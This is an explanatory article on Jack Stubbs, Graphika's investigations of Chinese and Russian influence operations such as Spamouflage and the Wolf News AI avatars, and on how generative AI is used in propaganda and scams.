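# Jack Stubbs and Graphika on AI-generated deepfakes in influence operations

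## Jack Stubbs, Graphika and how covert influence operations are investigated

Jack Stubbs is a former Reuters journalist who has spent about a decade investigating how states, and more recently scammers, deceive people online. Stubbs worked for much of that time at Graphika, a New York company that tracks online networks, and ran its intelligence team. In 2023 Graphika published the first case it had seen of a state-aligned operation using video of AI-generated people, who appeared as newsreaders for an invented broadcaster called Wolf News.

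An influence operation is a coordinated, deceptive effort to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it. The hiding matters most because readers who take a post for a neighbour's opinion have no reason to discount it, as they could if they knew a foreign government had paid for it. Platforms' security staff, the FBI, reporters and private companies all try to uncover the people behind such posts, and Stubbs has done so from several of those positions.

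### From Moscow to OpenAI

Stubbs joined Reuters as an intern in July 2013, spent three years in Moscow as a Russia correspondent and began covering cybersecurity from London in May 2018, according to Roush's *Cybersecurity reporter Stubbs departing Reuters*. The biography in Graphika's *A World Class Team* adds that Stubbs reported from Ukraine, and from more than ten countries in all. Stubbs left Reuters to become Graphika's director of investigations and was its vice president of intelligence in 2023. By September 2024, Stubbs was its chief intelligence officer, according to Fortune (2024).

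By October 2025, Stubbs had moved from Graphika to OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team, which looks for people misusing the company's AI models, and was investigating scams. In *Scams in the Age of AI* (2025), a talk for OpenAI's public forum, he described the step from journalism to open-source intelligence (investigation using publicly available information) as a small one. He said both jobs are essentially about finding hard questions and then trying to answer them.

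He also said of his years at Reuters, "We exposed corrupt Russian oligarchs and they were sanctioned." Other stories, he said, exposed cybersecurity flaws and the law changed. Stubbs named no articles, but two Reuters investigations fit the description well, though what followed each was a little less straightforward than his remark suggests.

### The Reuters investigations

The likely oligarch is Kirill Shamalov, who in 2013 married Vladimir Putin's younger daughter, Katerina Tikhonova. In December 2015 Stubbs and three colleagues described how Shamalov's wealth had suddenly grown in Reuters' *The Man Who Married Putin's Daughter And Then Made A Fortune*. They got descriptive detail from wedding guests and resort staff, but traced the money largely through company filings and other public statements. Shamalov's investment company had borrowed 78.9 billion roubles, then about $1.3 billion,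 and Shamalov had told a Russian newspaper that the lender was Gazprombank, where his brother was a deputy chairman. He used the loan to buy 17 percent of the petrochemical company Sibur from Gennady Timchenko, a longtime associate of Putin, raising his own holding to 21.3 percent. Reuters valued that holding at $2.85 billion, based on the price a Chinese company had just agreed to pay for a smaller stake. Timchenko's spokesman said the sale was at a market price, and the Kremlin said Shamalov's activities were lawful. The article was part of *Comrade Capitalism*, a Reuters series by Grey, Bush and colleagues on how Putin's associates drew money from the state.

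Reuters (2015) noted that neither Shamalov nor Sibur was under sanctions at the end of 2015. The United States sanctioned Shamalov in April 2018, by which time his marriage was over, according to Bloomberg's *Putin Family Split Offers Peek at Secret Dealings of Russia Inc* (2018). The legal ground in the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Designates Russian Oligarchs, Officials, and Entities* was that he operated in Russia's energy sector, not corruption, which Reuters had not proved either. But the Treasury's short biography of him follows the Reuters article closely, without credit. Reuters had written that Shamalov "joined the ranks of the billionaire elite around the president"; the Treasury used the same phrase with "Putin" at the end. The biography also seems to count the Sibur purchase twice, an easy mistake when condensing someone else's text in a hurry. So officials had very probably read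 the story. They might have sanctioned him without it, since they sanctioned six other oligarchs the same day.

In June 2017, Schectman, Volz and Stubbs reported in *Under pressure, Western tech firms bow to Russian demands* that companies including Cisco, IBM and SAP were letting Russian authorities inspect the source code of security products as a condition of selling them in Russia. Source code is the set of instructions that make up a program, and reading it makes it easier to find a way to break in. The reporters used a Russian defence agency's published records to count the reviews, and found that 13 Western products were reviewed between 1996 and 2013, and 28 in the three years before the article.

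That October, Schectman, Volz and Stubbs reported in *HP Enterprise let Russia scrutinize cyberdefense system used by Pentagon* (2017) that Hewlett Packard Enterprise had let a testing company with close ties to the Russian military examine its ArcSight software. American military analysts relied on ArcSight to warn them of attacks on their networks. The company said the review took place under close supervision at its own site outside Russia, and that no code left the premises. A Pentagon spokeswoman said the company had not told the agency that runs the military's networks about the review. Nobody the reporters spoke to for either article knew of a hack that had resulted from such a review.

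Congress acted on the risk anyway, passing a disclosure rule the following summer that was drafted after the Reuters investigation, as Schectman reported in *U.S. Congress passes bill forcing tech companies to disclose foreign software probes* (2018), with Stubbs contributing from Moscow. Technology companies would have to tell the Pentagon if they had let countries such as Russia or China examine software they sold to the US military. The Office of Senator Jeanne Shaheen, who wrote the provision, called it the first of its kind. It became law in 2018, but the Pentagon did not propose the purchasing rule to carry it out until November 2024, in the Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement*.

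From London, Stubbs turned to "Cloud Hopper", a Chinese hacking campaign. Hackers broke into companies that run other companies' computer systems, then used the connecting machines to enter the clients' networks. American prosecutors had already charged two Chinese nationals over it in December 2018, without naming the victims. *Inside the West's failed fight against China's 'Cloud Hopper' hackers* (2019), by Stubbs, Menn and Bing, drew on 30 interviews and hundreds of pages of internal documents and court filings to name eight service providers, among them IBM, Fujitsu and Hewlett Packard Enterprise. Its more damaging finding was that providers had withheld information from hacked clients for fear of lawsuits and bad publicity. Some victims may never have learned they were hacked. China denied any involvement. In July 2020 the European Union included Cloud Hopper in its first sanctions for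 cyber-attacks, announced in EEAS's *EU imposes the first ever sanctions against cyber-attacks*, though the announcement does not link the decision to the Reuters report.

The next cases were two fake news sites from the 2020 American election campaign. The first, Peace Data, was aimed at left-wing readers. On September 1, Facebook and Twitter, acting on an FBI tip, identified it as the centre of a Russian campaign. More than twenty journalists had written for it without knowing who was behind it, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2020). One of them, Laura Walters, had submitted an article about Chinese political influence in New Zealand. Reuters' *Duped by Russia, freelancers ensnared in disinformation campaign* quotes an email in which "Alice Schultz", the site's communications manager, thanked Walters and deplored the meddling of "totalitarian countries like China (or Russia)". According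 to the Social Science Research Council, Peace Data denied the allegations and soon stopped publishing.

A month later, in *Russian operation masqueraded as right-wing news site to target U.S. voters* (2020), Stubbs revealed a right-wing counterpart to Peace Data, the Newsroom for American and European Based Citizens (NAEBC). Two people familiar with an FBI inquiry told Stubbs that the site's operators were associated with the Internet Research Agency, the St. Petersburg organisation that US prosecutors accuse of playing a key role in Russia's interference in the 2016 election. Facebook and Twitter had linked Peace Data to the same organisation.

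### Invented people and invented faces

Alice Schultz was a persona, an invented identity behind which an operator posts. Propagandists have long used personas, but Peace Data gave its editors a newer feature, photographs of people who had never existed. The Week's *Russian agency behind US election meddling 'created fake left-wing news site'*, citing the Guardian, reports that the photographs were made with generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN is an older kind of image-making AI in which two programs train against each other. One produces faces, the other tries to tell them from photographs of real people, and the first improves until the second can no longer do it reliably. If an operator steals a stranger's photograph, an investigator may find the original with an image search, but a GAN-generated face has no original to find.

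Peace Data never attracted a large following, and what reach it had depended on real freelancers, whom it offered between $75 and $250 an article.

Such a portrait is already a deepfake in the broad sense that suits this subject, which is an image, recording or video, made or altered by AI, that shows something that did not happen or someone who does not exist. Video is a more serious concern because the invented person can talk. The Wolf News anchors were avatars, computer-generated presenters that speak whatever script a user types in.

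### What Graphika is and who pays for it

Graphika calls itself a network analysis company. It maps the connections between accounts and follows material as it passes between them. Graphika's *The #Americans* (2024) describes the company's customers as large companies and public bodies in fields that include intelligence, technology, media and banking. They buy help with platform safety, cyber threats and communications.

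The free public reports are therefore the public part of a business. *The #Americans* draws on a paid intelligence service and ends by inviting readers to request a demonstration. This commercial interest doesn't make the findings wrong, and a company that sells accuracy has a lot to lose from a bad attribution. But Graphika also sells protection against online threats, which gives it an incentive to treat them as important. Some of its more useful practices, such as reporting how few people saw an operation's posts, go against that incentive.

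### How an investigation runs

*The #Americans* shows the method well because Graphika lists much of its evidence. The report covers Spamouflage, also called Dragonbridge, a Chinese state-linked influence operation that Graphika has tracked since 2019. The analysts identified 15 accounts on X and one on TikTok whose operators posed as Americans or as campaigners on American issues.

Investigators start by finding accounts that belong together. In this case, the analysts had five years of Spamouflage material for comparison. The suspect accounts spread cartoons and videos that Graphika, Microsoft, the security company Recorded Future and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, had separately identified as the operation's own. They also reshared one another's posts. One account promoted a group on X called "NO WAR", and 11 of its 25 members were among the 15 accounts under study.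 The analysts then checked whether the people shown in the profiles were real, and found stock photographs used as profile pictures, and biographies with inconsistent details.

Reused images can tie a new identity to an old one. Before an X account called itself "Harlan Report", its profile picture showed a figure, probably AI-generated, that also appeared in a Spamouflage video attacking President Joe Biden. Under an earlier name, the account had also posted a cartoon of the Chinese virologist Yan Limeng, one of Spamouflage's most frequent targets. The operator deleted the cartoon after changing names, but Graphika reproduces it.

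Analysts next look at timing, checking whether the same few accounts repeatedly post the same things, close together and across several platforms. One match means little, because strangers share the same joke all the time. Graphika does not say how many matches it takes before chance is no longer a good explanation, so analysts have to use their judgement.

Operators also make mistakes. A supposed anti-war activist shared the "NO WAR" group with a caption in Chinese, which X had very likely added automatically because the operator was using the site or a device in that language. A supposed American journalism student posted a few words in Chinese about a utility bill, then deleted them. On their own, such slips are weak evidence because they suggest only that the operator uses Chinese, and many Americans use their phones in Chinese.

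Attribution, or naming who is responsible, involves two claims. The first is that these accounts belong to Spamouflage. Graphika publishes a good deal of evidence for this, but it redacted the screenshots, which makes the work harder for outsiders to repeat. The second is that people linked to the Chinese state run Spamouflage. Graphika holds this with high confidence, based partly on public evidence and partly on assessments from "industry partners" that readers have to take on trust. Those assessments may well be the stronger evidence, since platforms, unlike outside analysts, can see where their users log in from. At OpenAI, Stubbs has a similar inside view of what people ask the company's models to do.

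Graphika could not say with high confidence that a TikTok account called Abby News was part of Spamouflage, although the account had posted videos identical or nearly identical to Harlan Report's, sometimes within hours, and Harlan Report had linked to it.

### What "likely" and "high confidence" mean

Words like "likely" carry fixed meanings in *The #Americans*. Graphika prints the range of probability that each one stands for:

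| Term | Probability that the hypothesis is correct |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Real chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain(ly) | 95–99% |

Analysts grade the evidence on a separate confidence scale. Low confidence means that the information comes from a source they do not trust, or that they could not corroborate it independently. Medium confidence means that they could not corroborate it sufficiently, or that it can be interpreted in more than one way. High confidence requires several trusted sources and full corroboration. Confidence can differ from likelihood, since an analyst might have excellent evidence that something has only an even chance of being true.

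Graphika shows no calculation behind the percentages, so they are best read as a commitment to use words consistently, not as measurements. They cover the 2024 report and should not be applied to the Wolf News report from the year before.

Graphika's probability terms matter for claims about deepfakes. It calls the personas in *The #Americans* "almost certainly" inauthentic, which means a probability of at least 95 percent on its scale. It calls the recycled Harlan picture only "likely" AI-generated, which could mean a probability as low as 55 percent.

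## Investigations of Spamouflage: AI news anchors in 2023, fake American voters in 2024

Graphika's researchers named Spamouflage in 2019. The accounts they had found used spam as camouflage, burying political posts among random videos and pictures, according to Michigan Public's *Meta says Chinese, Russian influence operations are among the biggest* (2023). *Pro-CCP Spamouflage campaign experiments with new tactics targeting the US* (Thomas, 2024), an Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) study, dates the operation to at least 2017. Many early posts looked as if someone had made them in Microsoft Paint, with several paragraphs of Mandarin and a picture or two. In 2020 the operators added videos with automated voices and, according to Graphika's *Spamouflage Dragon Goes to America*, began making English videos about American foreign policy, racial inequality and the coronavirus. Most of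 the material reached almost nobody, but Graphika's *Spamouflage Breakout* reported that a few posts later reached popular influencers and that a few dozen YouTube videos found sizeable followings.

Researchers had long suspected that the many clusters of accounts were part of one operation, but could not prove it. In August 2023 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it had proved the connection. *Raising Online Defenses Through Transparency and Collaboration* (Rosen, 2023) linked the whole operation to "individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement".

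*Adversarial Threat Report* (Nimmo, Torrey and colleagues, 2023) sets out Meta's evidence on Spamouflage, which Ben Nimmo had helped discover at Graphika before moving to Meta. Operators in different parts of China kept office hours, posting in bursts in the mid-morning and early afternoon, Beijing time, and stopping for lunch and supper. Some were hundreds of miles apart but connected through the same proxy servers, often in the United States. Hundreds of accounts posted the same supposedly personal comments, and occasionally a comment included a serial number, as if the operator had copied it from a numbered list.

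Meta removed 7,704 Facebook accounts and 954 Pages. About 560,000 accounts followed those Pages, but the operators had probably bought the Pages from spammers, along with fake followers mostly in Vietnam, Bangladesh and Brazil. One Page switched abruptly from lingerie advertisements in Chinese to posts in English about riots in Kazakhstan.

Meta did not explain how it linked these patterns to law enforcement, so outsiders can judge the evidence of coordination but not that link. Other evidence supports the link. In April 2023 the US Justice Department charged 34 Chinese police officers, alleging that a police task force called the 912 Special Project Working Group was a troll farm that attacked Chinese dissidents in the United States. *How a Chinese Influence Operation Is Targeting Pro-Trump Communities Online* (Thomas, 2024) notes a suspected link between that group and Spamouflage. In Scripps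 News' *How China is using Spamouflage to influence US voters*, Stubbs said operators had posted what appeared to be internal operating instructions, possibly by mistake.

### The Wolf News anchors

In late 2022 Graphika's analysts noticed Spamouflage accounts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube promoting two videos with newsreaders. They described the case in Graphika's *Deepfake It Till You Make It* (2023), which carries a team byline. Stubbs discussed it with the press.

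Much of each video was typical of Spamouflage, with a few minutes of stock images and news clips under a robotic English voiceover. One accused the US government of "hypocritical repetition of empty rhetoric" on gun violence. The other stressed how much the world economy needed China and the United States to cooperate. But both also had news anchors, a man and a woman, and the logo of an outlet called Wolf News.

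The analysts first thought the anchors were paid actors. This was a sensible guess because in 2021 Graphika had examined an operation in Pakistan that used commercial script readers to narrate fake news reports.

They then ran a reverse image search, which looks for the same or very similar pictures online. A GAN-generated face would probably have had no matches, but these faces appeared in marketing videos in English, Arabic, Romanian and Spanish that had no connection to China. The woman was promoting a consulting company in India. The man was advertising freight-broker services, and introduced himself with "Hello, my name is Mr. Cruise. And I'm an avatar."

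The analysts traced all the videos to Synthesia, a London company that sells avatars. Its website offered the same two faces as stock avatars, named "Anna" and "Jason". This evidence is unusually solid because anyone could check the faces against the catalogue. It also shows that stock avatars are a poor choice for anyone with something to hide, since the same face is sold to many customers and appears all over the internet.

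Graphika claimed only that this was the first state-aligned use of such video it had seen. The New York Times article *The People Onscreen Are Fake* (2023) went further, calling it "the first known instance". Stubbs's statement to the newspaper was closer to Graphika's claim: "This is the first time we've seen this in the wild." The difference matters because the anchors had briefly fooled professional analysts, so an earlier pair could have gone undetected.

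One of Graphika's four conclusions was that the main benefit to the operators was fast, cheap production, since Synthesia could make a video in minutes and subscriptions started at $30 a month. An avatar is cheaper than an actor, but it adds a small expense compared with most Spamouflage videos, which had no presenter.

Graphika also judged that the avatars did not make up for the videos' other weaknesses. The scripts were full of grammatical mistakes, the operators relied on fake accounts to spread the videos, and none got more than 300 views. The real audience may have been even smaller, because the operation's own accounts can add to a view count.

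The operators had bought a commercial service instead of building their own, so Graphika expected propagandists to keep using whatever was easiest to get. The companies selling these products therefore have part of the job of stopping them. Finally, Graphika predicted more experiments and more convincing results, especially from combining tools, for instance by having a language model write an avatar's script, which would have fixed the grammatical errors in the Wolf News scripts.

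*Disinformation groups used AI to spread propaganda*, published by DeepLearning.AI, reports that in January 2023 a specialist in African geopolitics found more videos, in which avatars claimed to be Americans and praised Burkina Faso's military ruler, Ibrahim Traoré. Graphika did not know who had made them, but wrote that other actors had moved quickly to "adopt the exact same tactics". The groups behind these videos and Wolf News probably found the same cheap product independently, since hardly anyone had seen Wolf News and Graphika had not yet written about it. Independent discovery would support Graphika's point about easily available tools better than imitation would.

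### Synthesia and the actors

Synthesia already prohibited political content when someone made the Wolf News videos. It also promised on its website that staff or systems would screen everything before release, but the screening evidently missed these videos. Synthesia said it had banned the customer behind the Burkina Faso videos but wouldn't say who it was, according to PetaPixel's *Venezuelan Government is Using Deepfaked Presenters to Spread Disinformation* (2023).

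Synthesia later replaced the ban with narrower rules. It now accepts political content only from enterprise customers whose identity it has verified, and they must use custom avatars instead of stock ones. The rules make honest political customers easier to trace, but they do less to stop people who ignore them, as the makers of the Wolf News videos ignored the previous rule. Enforcement still depends largely on whether the company recognises undeclared political videos.

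Each stock avatar is modelled on a real actor, and some of those actors' likenesses have been used in propaganda. Futurism's *People will think I am involved in the coup* recounts Guardian interviews with two actors whose faces appeared in campaigns other than Wolf News. Mark Torres, a creative director in London, was shocked to see his likeness promoting military rule "in a country I did not know existed". Dan Dewhirst, whose likeness appeared in Venezuelan propaganda, said that he might have lost clients and that the episode had been very damaging to his mental health. A Synthesia spokesperson said the company explains its terms and safeguards to actors at the start, and conceded that its processes "may not be perfect". In *Synthesia launches talent experience program*, Voica later announced support for the actors and a scheme to give them equity.

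### Fake Americans

By September 2024, when Graphika published *The #Americans*, some Spamouflage operators were working hard on their characters. One claimed to live in a state that allowed abortion and to worry about women in states that did not. Graphika recounts that another, playing an anti-war activist, posted nothing for three weeks and then blamed a "depression relapse". Others were less careful, and Klepper (2024), in *China-linked ‘Spamouflage’ network of fake social media users mimics Americans*, quotes a biography that reads "Broken English, brilliant brain, I love Trump".

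The operators criticised both parties. They attacked Joe Biden most, and Kamala Harris more after he left the race, but they also attacked Donald Trump. Stubbs said in Michigan Public's *China is pushing divisive political messages online using fake U.S. voters* (2024) that the operators seemed to be building identities around patriotism, not around a party or candidate. That fits the view of American intelligence officials, who did not think Beijing planned to influence the presidential result.

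Besides the slips into Chinese, some accounts' histories exposed them. An X user called "Common fireman", who used American flags as pictures, had previously posted in Korean as Deep Red, a pro-China outlet that Graphika had monitored since 2020. Harlan Report, the supposed conservative news outlet, began on X as "Warrior Harlan", a military veteran in New York. In late 2023 the account claimed to be a 29-year-old Trump supporter, and later a 31-year-old influencer in Florida. The deleted cartoon and the reused, probably AI-generated profile picture connected these identities to Spamouflage.

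In July 2024, Harlan Report's TikTok account posted the one video that drew a large audience. It mocked Biden and got 1.5 million views, at least 5,000 times as many as any Wolf News video.

AI probably had little or nothing to do with Harlan Report's hit video. Graphika found material elsewhere in the operation that was almost certainly AI-generated, but it describes Harlan Report's videos as short vertical clips, typically recut from real American news footage, with a line of capital letters across the top. The AI-generated picture was on the persona's X account, not in the video. *CCP Is Impersonating Americans to Influence 2024 Elections* (2024), published by AMAC, a conservative membership group, says the video claimed to show Biden making a sexual remark at a NATO summit and that there was something wrong with the transcript. If the deception was in the caption, anyone with a basic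 video editor could have made it. Altered sound could have involved AI, but Graphika reports none.

Stubbs attributed the success to volume, saying that "every now and then a little bit of it will stick", but he doubted that this would work in the long run. Luck surely played a part, but several other Harlan Report videos also did well on TikTok, so the persona may have found a format that people liked. TikTok banned the account and X suspended its counterpart, according to Axios' *Chinese-linked online network is stoking U.S. political divisions* (2024).

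### The accounts that found an audience

Five months earlier, Thomas had identified four Spamouflage accounts on X that posed as Trump supporters and did considerably better than most of the accounts in Graphika's set. Thomas called the tactic "MAGAflage". One account, @ktwsports, posed as "Ben", a 43-year-old patriot from Los Angeles, and used photographs stolen from a Danish travel blogger.

In February 2024 "Ben" shared a video from the Russian state broadcaster RT. It accused Biden and the CIA of sending the head of a neo-Nazi group into the war in Ukraine, though records show that the man was on parole in Florida at the time. The conspiracy theorist Alex Jones reposted it. Thomas counted more than 416,000 views for the original post and 365,500 for Jones's.

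Thomas inferred from the spelling and grammar that a person had written the account's posts. Another account, @WubbaLubbaDub18, allows a rough before-and-after comparison. It resumed posting in May 2023 after a year's silence, often sharing AI-generated mock film posters, and at first got no response. In the middle of that month the operator began engaging with genuine Trump supporters, and by the end of the month the account's posts were drawing dozens of reactions. At some point the operator also paid for X Premium, which ranks a user's replies higher, so that may explain some of the increase. Still, the increase coincided with the operator's engagement with other users rather than with the introduction of AI.

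@WubbaLubbaDub18 also repackaged a standard Chinese message about a new Huawei phone. Other Spamouflage accounts presented the phone as a victory over American sanctions and got little if any response from outside the network. @WubbaLubbaDub18 presented it as a failure by Biden, and two posts drew between 16,000 and 20,000 views each. A divisive subject alone did not guarantee outside engagement, since a separate group of Spamouflage accounts copied viral posts about immigration and drag queens and still got almost all their engagement from one another.

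Graphika regards the MAGAflage accounts as close to the ones it identified itself but separate from them, partly because the MAGAflage accounts focused only on Trump's supporters. The accounts Graphika identified sought an audience by resharing one another's posts, whereas the MAGAflage operators gained real followers by joining "follow trains", in which users agree to follow each other.

### Missing cases and missing effects

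Thomas could connect the MAGAflage accounts to Spamouflage only because the operators had reused old accounts without deleting their past posts. If they had used new accounts, outside researchers would have struggled to find them, though a platform might have found them using login data.

This makes it hard to say how often such operations succeed. Investigators like Graphika's and ISD's are good at showing who posted something and how, and sometimes with which tool. But they find the careless operators first, and those may also be the least persuasive. Meta had an inside view of thousands of accounts and also found little real engagement. That reduces the worry but doesn't remove it, because Meta too could count only what it had caught.

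View counts also cannot show whether anyone changed their mind. Some of the 1.5 million views will have come from people who already disliked Biden, and others from people who scrolled on after two seconds. Finding out whether minds changed would take surveys or experiments with viewers.

Views can also be the wrong measure of success. Darren Linvill, who co-directs a media forensics centre at Clemson University, said in ABC News' *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (2026) that Spamouflage had "no chance" of tipping any real political conversation. Linvill thought it had been more effective at suppressing information, because its accounts frequently harass members of the Chinese diaspora. Harassment only has to reach the person it is meant to frighten, so a post with few views may still have done what its author wanted.

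Some operators may not care about readers. Nimmo wondered whether they were "just trying to show the people who are paying them" how much they post. Thomas likewise suspects that they are bored junior staff with quotas to fill.

### The case against publicity

If no more than 300 people saw a Wolf News video, the New York Times gave the anchors a much larger audience than their makers had. Stubbs discussed the line between informing people and needlessly amplifying propaganda in *Spamouflage with Jack Stubbs*, a 2024 episode of The Active Measures Newsletter Podcast.

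Graphika's *Spamouflage* quotes part of the conversation, in which Stubbs said the company felt "a kind of responsibility and duty" to help inform public discussion, especially before an election. He called the threat "big and credible", but wanted talk of Chinese operations to stay "grounded in objective, fact-based analysis". This is a good reason to report accurately, but it doesn't establish how small an operation must be before it is better left alone.

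But the objection is weaker than it looks, because newspaper readers were told that the Wolf News anchors were fake, so few will have changed their views on gun control. A likelier harm is that they came away thinking foreign deepfakes were everywhere and they couldn't trust anything on a screen. Publishing the tiny view count helps prevent this if reporters repeat it prominently.

Thomas gives two further reasons to publish: a foreign government's attempt to sway voters belongs on the public record whether or not it works, and an operation that has failed for years may eventually succeed. Publication may also have had a practical benefit. Within days, X suspended the three accounts Thomas had identified by handle, though it did not say why.

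Another drawback of exposure is that operators can read the reports and learn which mistakes to avoid. Spamouflage's operators don't seem to have learned much. Two years after *The #Americans*, Graphika was still catching accounts through traces of Chinese typing, though any operators who had learned would be harder to catch.

### Spamouflage and AI in 2025 and 2026

Graphika published a sequel, *The #Americans - Season 2*, on October 30, 2026, days before the midterm elections and after Stubbs had left. The report described three sets of activity on X. An account called SpeedySMM, which had been posting about American politics since June 2025, appeared to replace one Graphika had earlier linked to Spamouflage. Four accounts with Spamouflage histories promoted "Josiah Taylor", a conservative persona with 14,700 followers. The third set centred on a Philippine culture account that had begun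 posting pro-China and divisive American material. A Chinese embassy spokesperson told the Associated Press that China "has never and will never interfere in the U.S. elections".

The analysts found full-width punctuation in all three sets, the wider commas and full stops that appear when people type English on a Chinese-language keyboard. Most engagement again came from inside the networks, though SpeedySMM was a partial exception. Graphika mentions AI once in its key findings, for a generated video criticising the democratic process.

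Other Chinese operators were using AI more heavily by then. In June 2026 OpenAI, where Stubbs now works, announced in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* that it had banned two clusters of ChatGPT accounts. One had generated comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. OpenAI judged that the accounts probably originated in China, a much broader claim than attributing them to Spamouflage.

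Spamouflage's most valuable new asset in 2026 was the Philippine account, which had more than 200,000 followers. Graphika could not tell whether the operators had bought, hijacked or otherwise acquired it.

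## Does generative AI make influence operations work better? Stubbs's view and the wider evidence

In April 2023, soon after the Wolf News report, Stubbs explained deepfakes in PBS News Hour's *How AI is being used to create ‘deepfakes’ online* (2023). He said film studios had been making fake images with computers for decades, but in the previous six months the tools had improved and anyone could now use them for "just a handful of dollars". Close inspection usually exposed the fakes, because the software was bad at hands and lettering. But they passed "a cursory glance", and people online often look at something for only a few seconds before they react. Stubbs himself had believed a fake picture of Pope Francis in a puffer jacket.

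Stubbs also worried that people would stop believing real recordings. His example was the Access Hollywood tape of Donald Trump boasting about groping women, which surfaced during the 2016 campaign. If it came out now, Stubbs said, it would be very easy to call it a fake and very hard to prove otherwise. That tape could probably still be authenticated, because a second man was on it and a television company held the original. An anonymous phone recording would be harder to authenticate. Counting how many people view fakes can't show how serious this problem is, because the harm would come from people dismissing genuine footage.

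By the 2024 election, Stubbs was stressing how little propaganda costs to make. The Wall Street Journal had found foreign TikTok networks, with accounts from China, Nigeria, Iran and Vietnam, aiming false and divisive political stories at Americans. "Anyone with $5 and a credit card can do this," Stubbs told the newspaper, according to Graphika's *Election 2024*. His remark addresses who can make propaganda, but not whether it works.

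### Old tricks in the scam business

Stubbs gave his fullest account of how criminals use AI in an October 2025 talk for the OpenAI forum, after he had moved to OpenAI. He said most scammers used AI to "scale old tricks" by writing messages faster, translating them into more languages and automating repetitive tasks. OpenAI had seen only isolated cases of the scam he said people imagine, a video call from someone who looks and sounds exactly like their boss. One scam centre, almost certainly in Myanmar, used ChatGPT to organise staff rotas and allocate dormitory places. Some of its workers also asked ChatGPT about the criminal penalties for this kind of work.

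His team divides a scam into the ping, the zing and the sting. Operation Wrong Number, which OpenAI thinks very likely ran from Cambodia, had all three. The ping is the first contact, for which the scammers used AI to write and translate text messages offering easy money for tasks such as liking social media posts. The zing is the long conversation that builds trust or excitement. The scammers sent testimonials from invented colleagues and sometimes paid out a little money to look legitimate. In the sting, they told victims to pay a deposit, a handling fee or a tax before they could withdraw their earnings, and disappeared once the money arrived. A fraudster could do all of this without AI, given enough staff who spoke the right languages.

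In Fox News' *OpenAI fights back as scammers use tech to grab cash and data*, Stubbs later called the change "an evolution rather than a revolution" and said the most common misuse he saw was basic translation. He was describing the method, not judging the damage to be small, and he found the ordinary uses in some ways more worrying than the deepfakes. Americans reported losing over $12 billion to scams in 2024, 25 percent more than the year before, though nobody knows how much of the increase is due to AI.

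He was more upbeat about ChatGPT as a defence. OpenAI estimated that people used it to check for scams up to three times as often as scammers used it. Stubbs described this as three people protecting themselves for every attempt at misuse. The comparison is shaky because a scammer can send the output of one session to thousands of phones.

Scammers also have an easier job than propagandists. They text their targets directly and can profit from a handful of replies, so cheaper messages lead fairly directly to more victims. A propagandist usually needs a large audience to notice a post, believe it and remember it. Stubbs's findings about scams therefore don't automatically apply to influence operations.

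### Nine operations compared

In November 2025, after Stubbs had left, Graphika examined this question across several operations in *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025). *Cheap Tricks* uses the ABC framework, which sorts the evidence by actor (who is behind an operation and whom they pretend to be), behaviour (how they produce and spread material) and content (what they post). In January 2023, researchers from Georgetown University, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory had used the same framework to predict what language models would change. They expected more propagandists working at greater scale, and more persuasive material that would be harder to detect.

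| Operation | Alignment or likely origin | Main use of AI | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doppelgänger | Russia | Articles for copies of real news sites | Little outside pro-Kremlin circles |
| CopyCop | Russia | Rewritten and translated news for invented outlets | Few reactions to posts, but "very high visibility" according to a French agency |
| Spamouflage | China | Presenters, profile pictures | Mostly tiny |
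| Falsos Amigos | China | Summaries and translations of state television articles | Not given |
| Shadow Play | Pro-China | Voiceovers and thumbnails for video essays | 120 million views, few genuine comments |
| Sneer Review | China | Short posts and replies to them | Almost none beyond artificial amplification |
| Operation Overload | Pro-Russia | Voiceovers, altered videos of officials | Little outside its own network |
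| Operation Undercut | Pro-Russia | Cartoons, altered videos | Little outside its own network |
| Celebrity impersonations | Pro-India | Imitations of famous voices | Rising views, few likes or comments |

Sadek and Fulde-Hardy conclude that the prediction about scale came true but the one about quality mostly did not. Falsos Amigos, a typical operation, used 11 websites and 16 social media accounts to pass off articles from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN as independent news in several languages. Its operators used AI to summarise the articles and design logos, but some of the pictures still had the CGTN logo on them, and one site's code contained the request for a "vibrant and sleek logo design".

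This matches Stubbs's view, but it isn't fully independent support, because he had built the team and its analysts presumably share some of his ways of thinking. Two of the cases are also harder to dismiss than the report suggests.

The first is Shadow Play, a group of at least 30 YouTube channels that the Australian Strategic Policy Institute exposed in 2023. The channels had published more than 4,500 videos about China's superiority over the United States, which drew 120 million views, or roughly 27,000 each. No Wolf News video got more than 300 views. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy discount the Shadow Play figure because some videos had no comments and others had comments that were probably fake. The operators may also have bought views. But many people watch videos without commenting, so a lack of comments doesn't prove that the views were fake. Outsiders can't tell from public counts whether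 the views were real, though YouTube probably could from its own data.

The second is CopyCop, whose operators set up more than 200 fake news websites in 2025 alone. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy found minimal engagement with its posts, yet they report that VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, judged the operation to have achieved very high visibility. Both assessments can be right if they were based on different measures. Most of the posts get little attention, but a story from one of them can spread among people who have never heard of the website. That happened with DC Weekly, a fake American news site run on very similar lines, which helped spread an invented story that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy of Ukraine had bought luxury yachts. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) recount in *Generative propaganda* that tens of thousands of social media users repeated the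 story, including members of the US Congress. Average engagement across all of a network's posts would hide a success like that.

### What OpenAI found in its own records

OpenAI rates the operations it exposes on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far a story spreads, not how many people believe it. Ben Nimmo devised the scale at Graphika before the 2020 election. Category One is activity on a single platform that doesn't spread beyond the operation's own accounts. In Category Two, the operators use several platforms but reach no real community, and in Category Three there are some signs of a real audience. A story has to leave social media to rate higher than that. It reaches Category Four when mainstream media carry it, Five when celebrities or other prominent people amplify it, and Six when it leads to a policy response or a call for violence.

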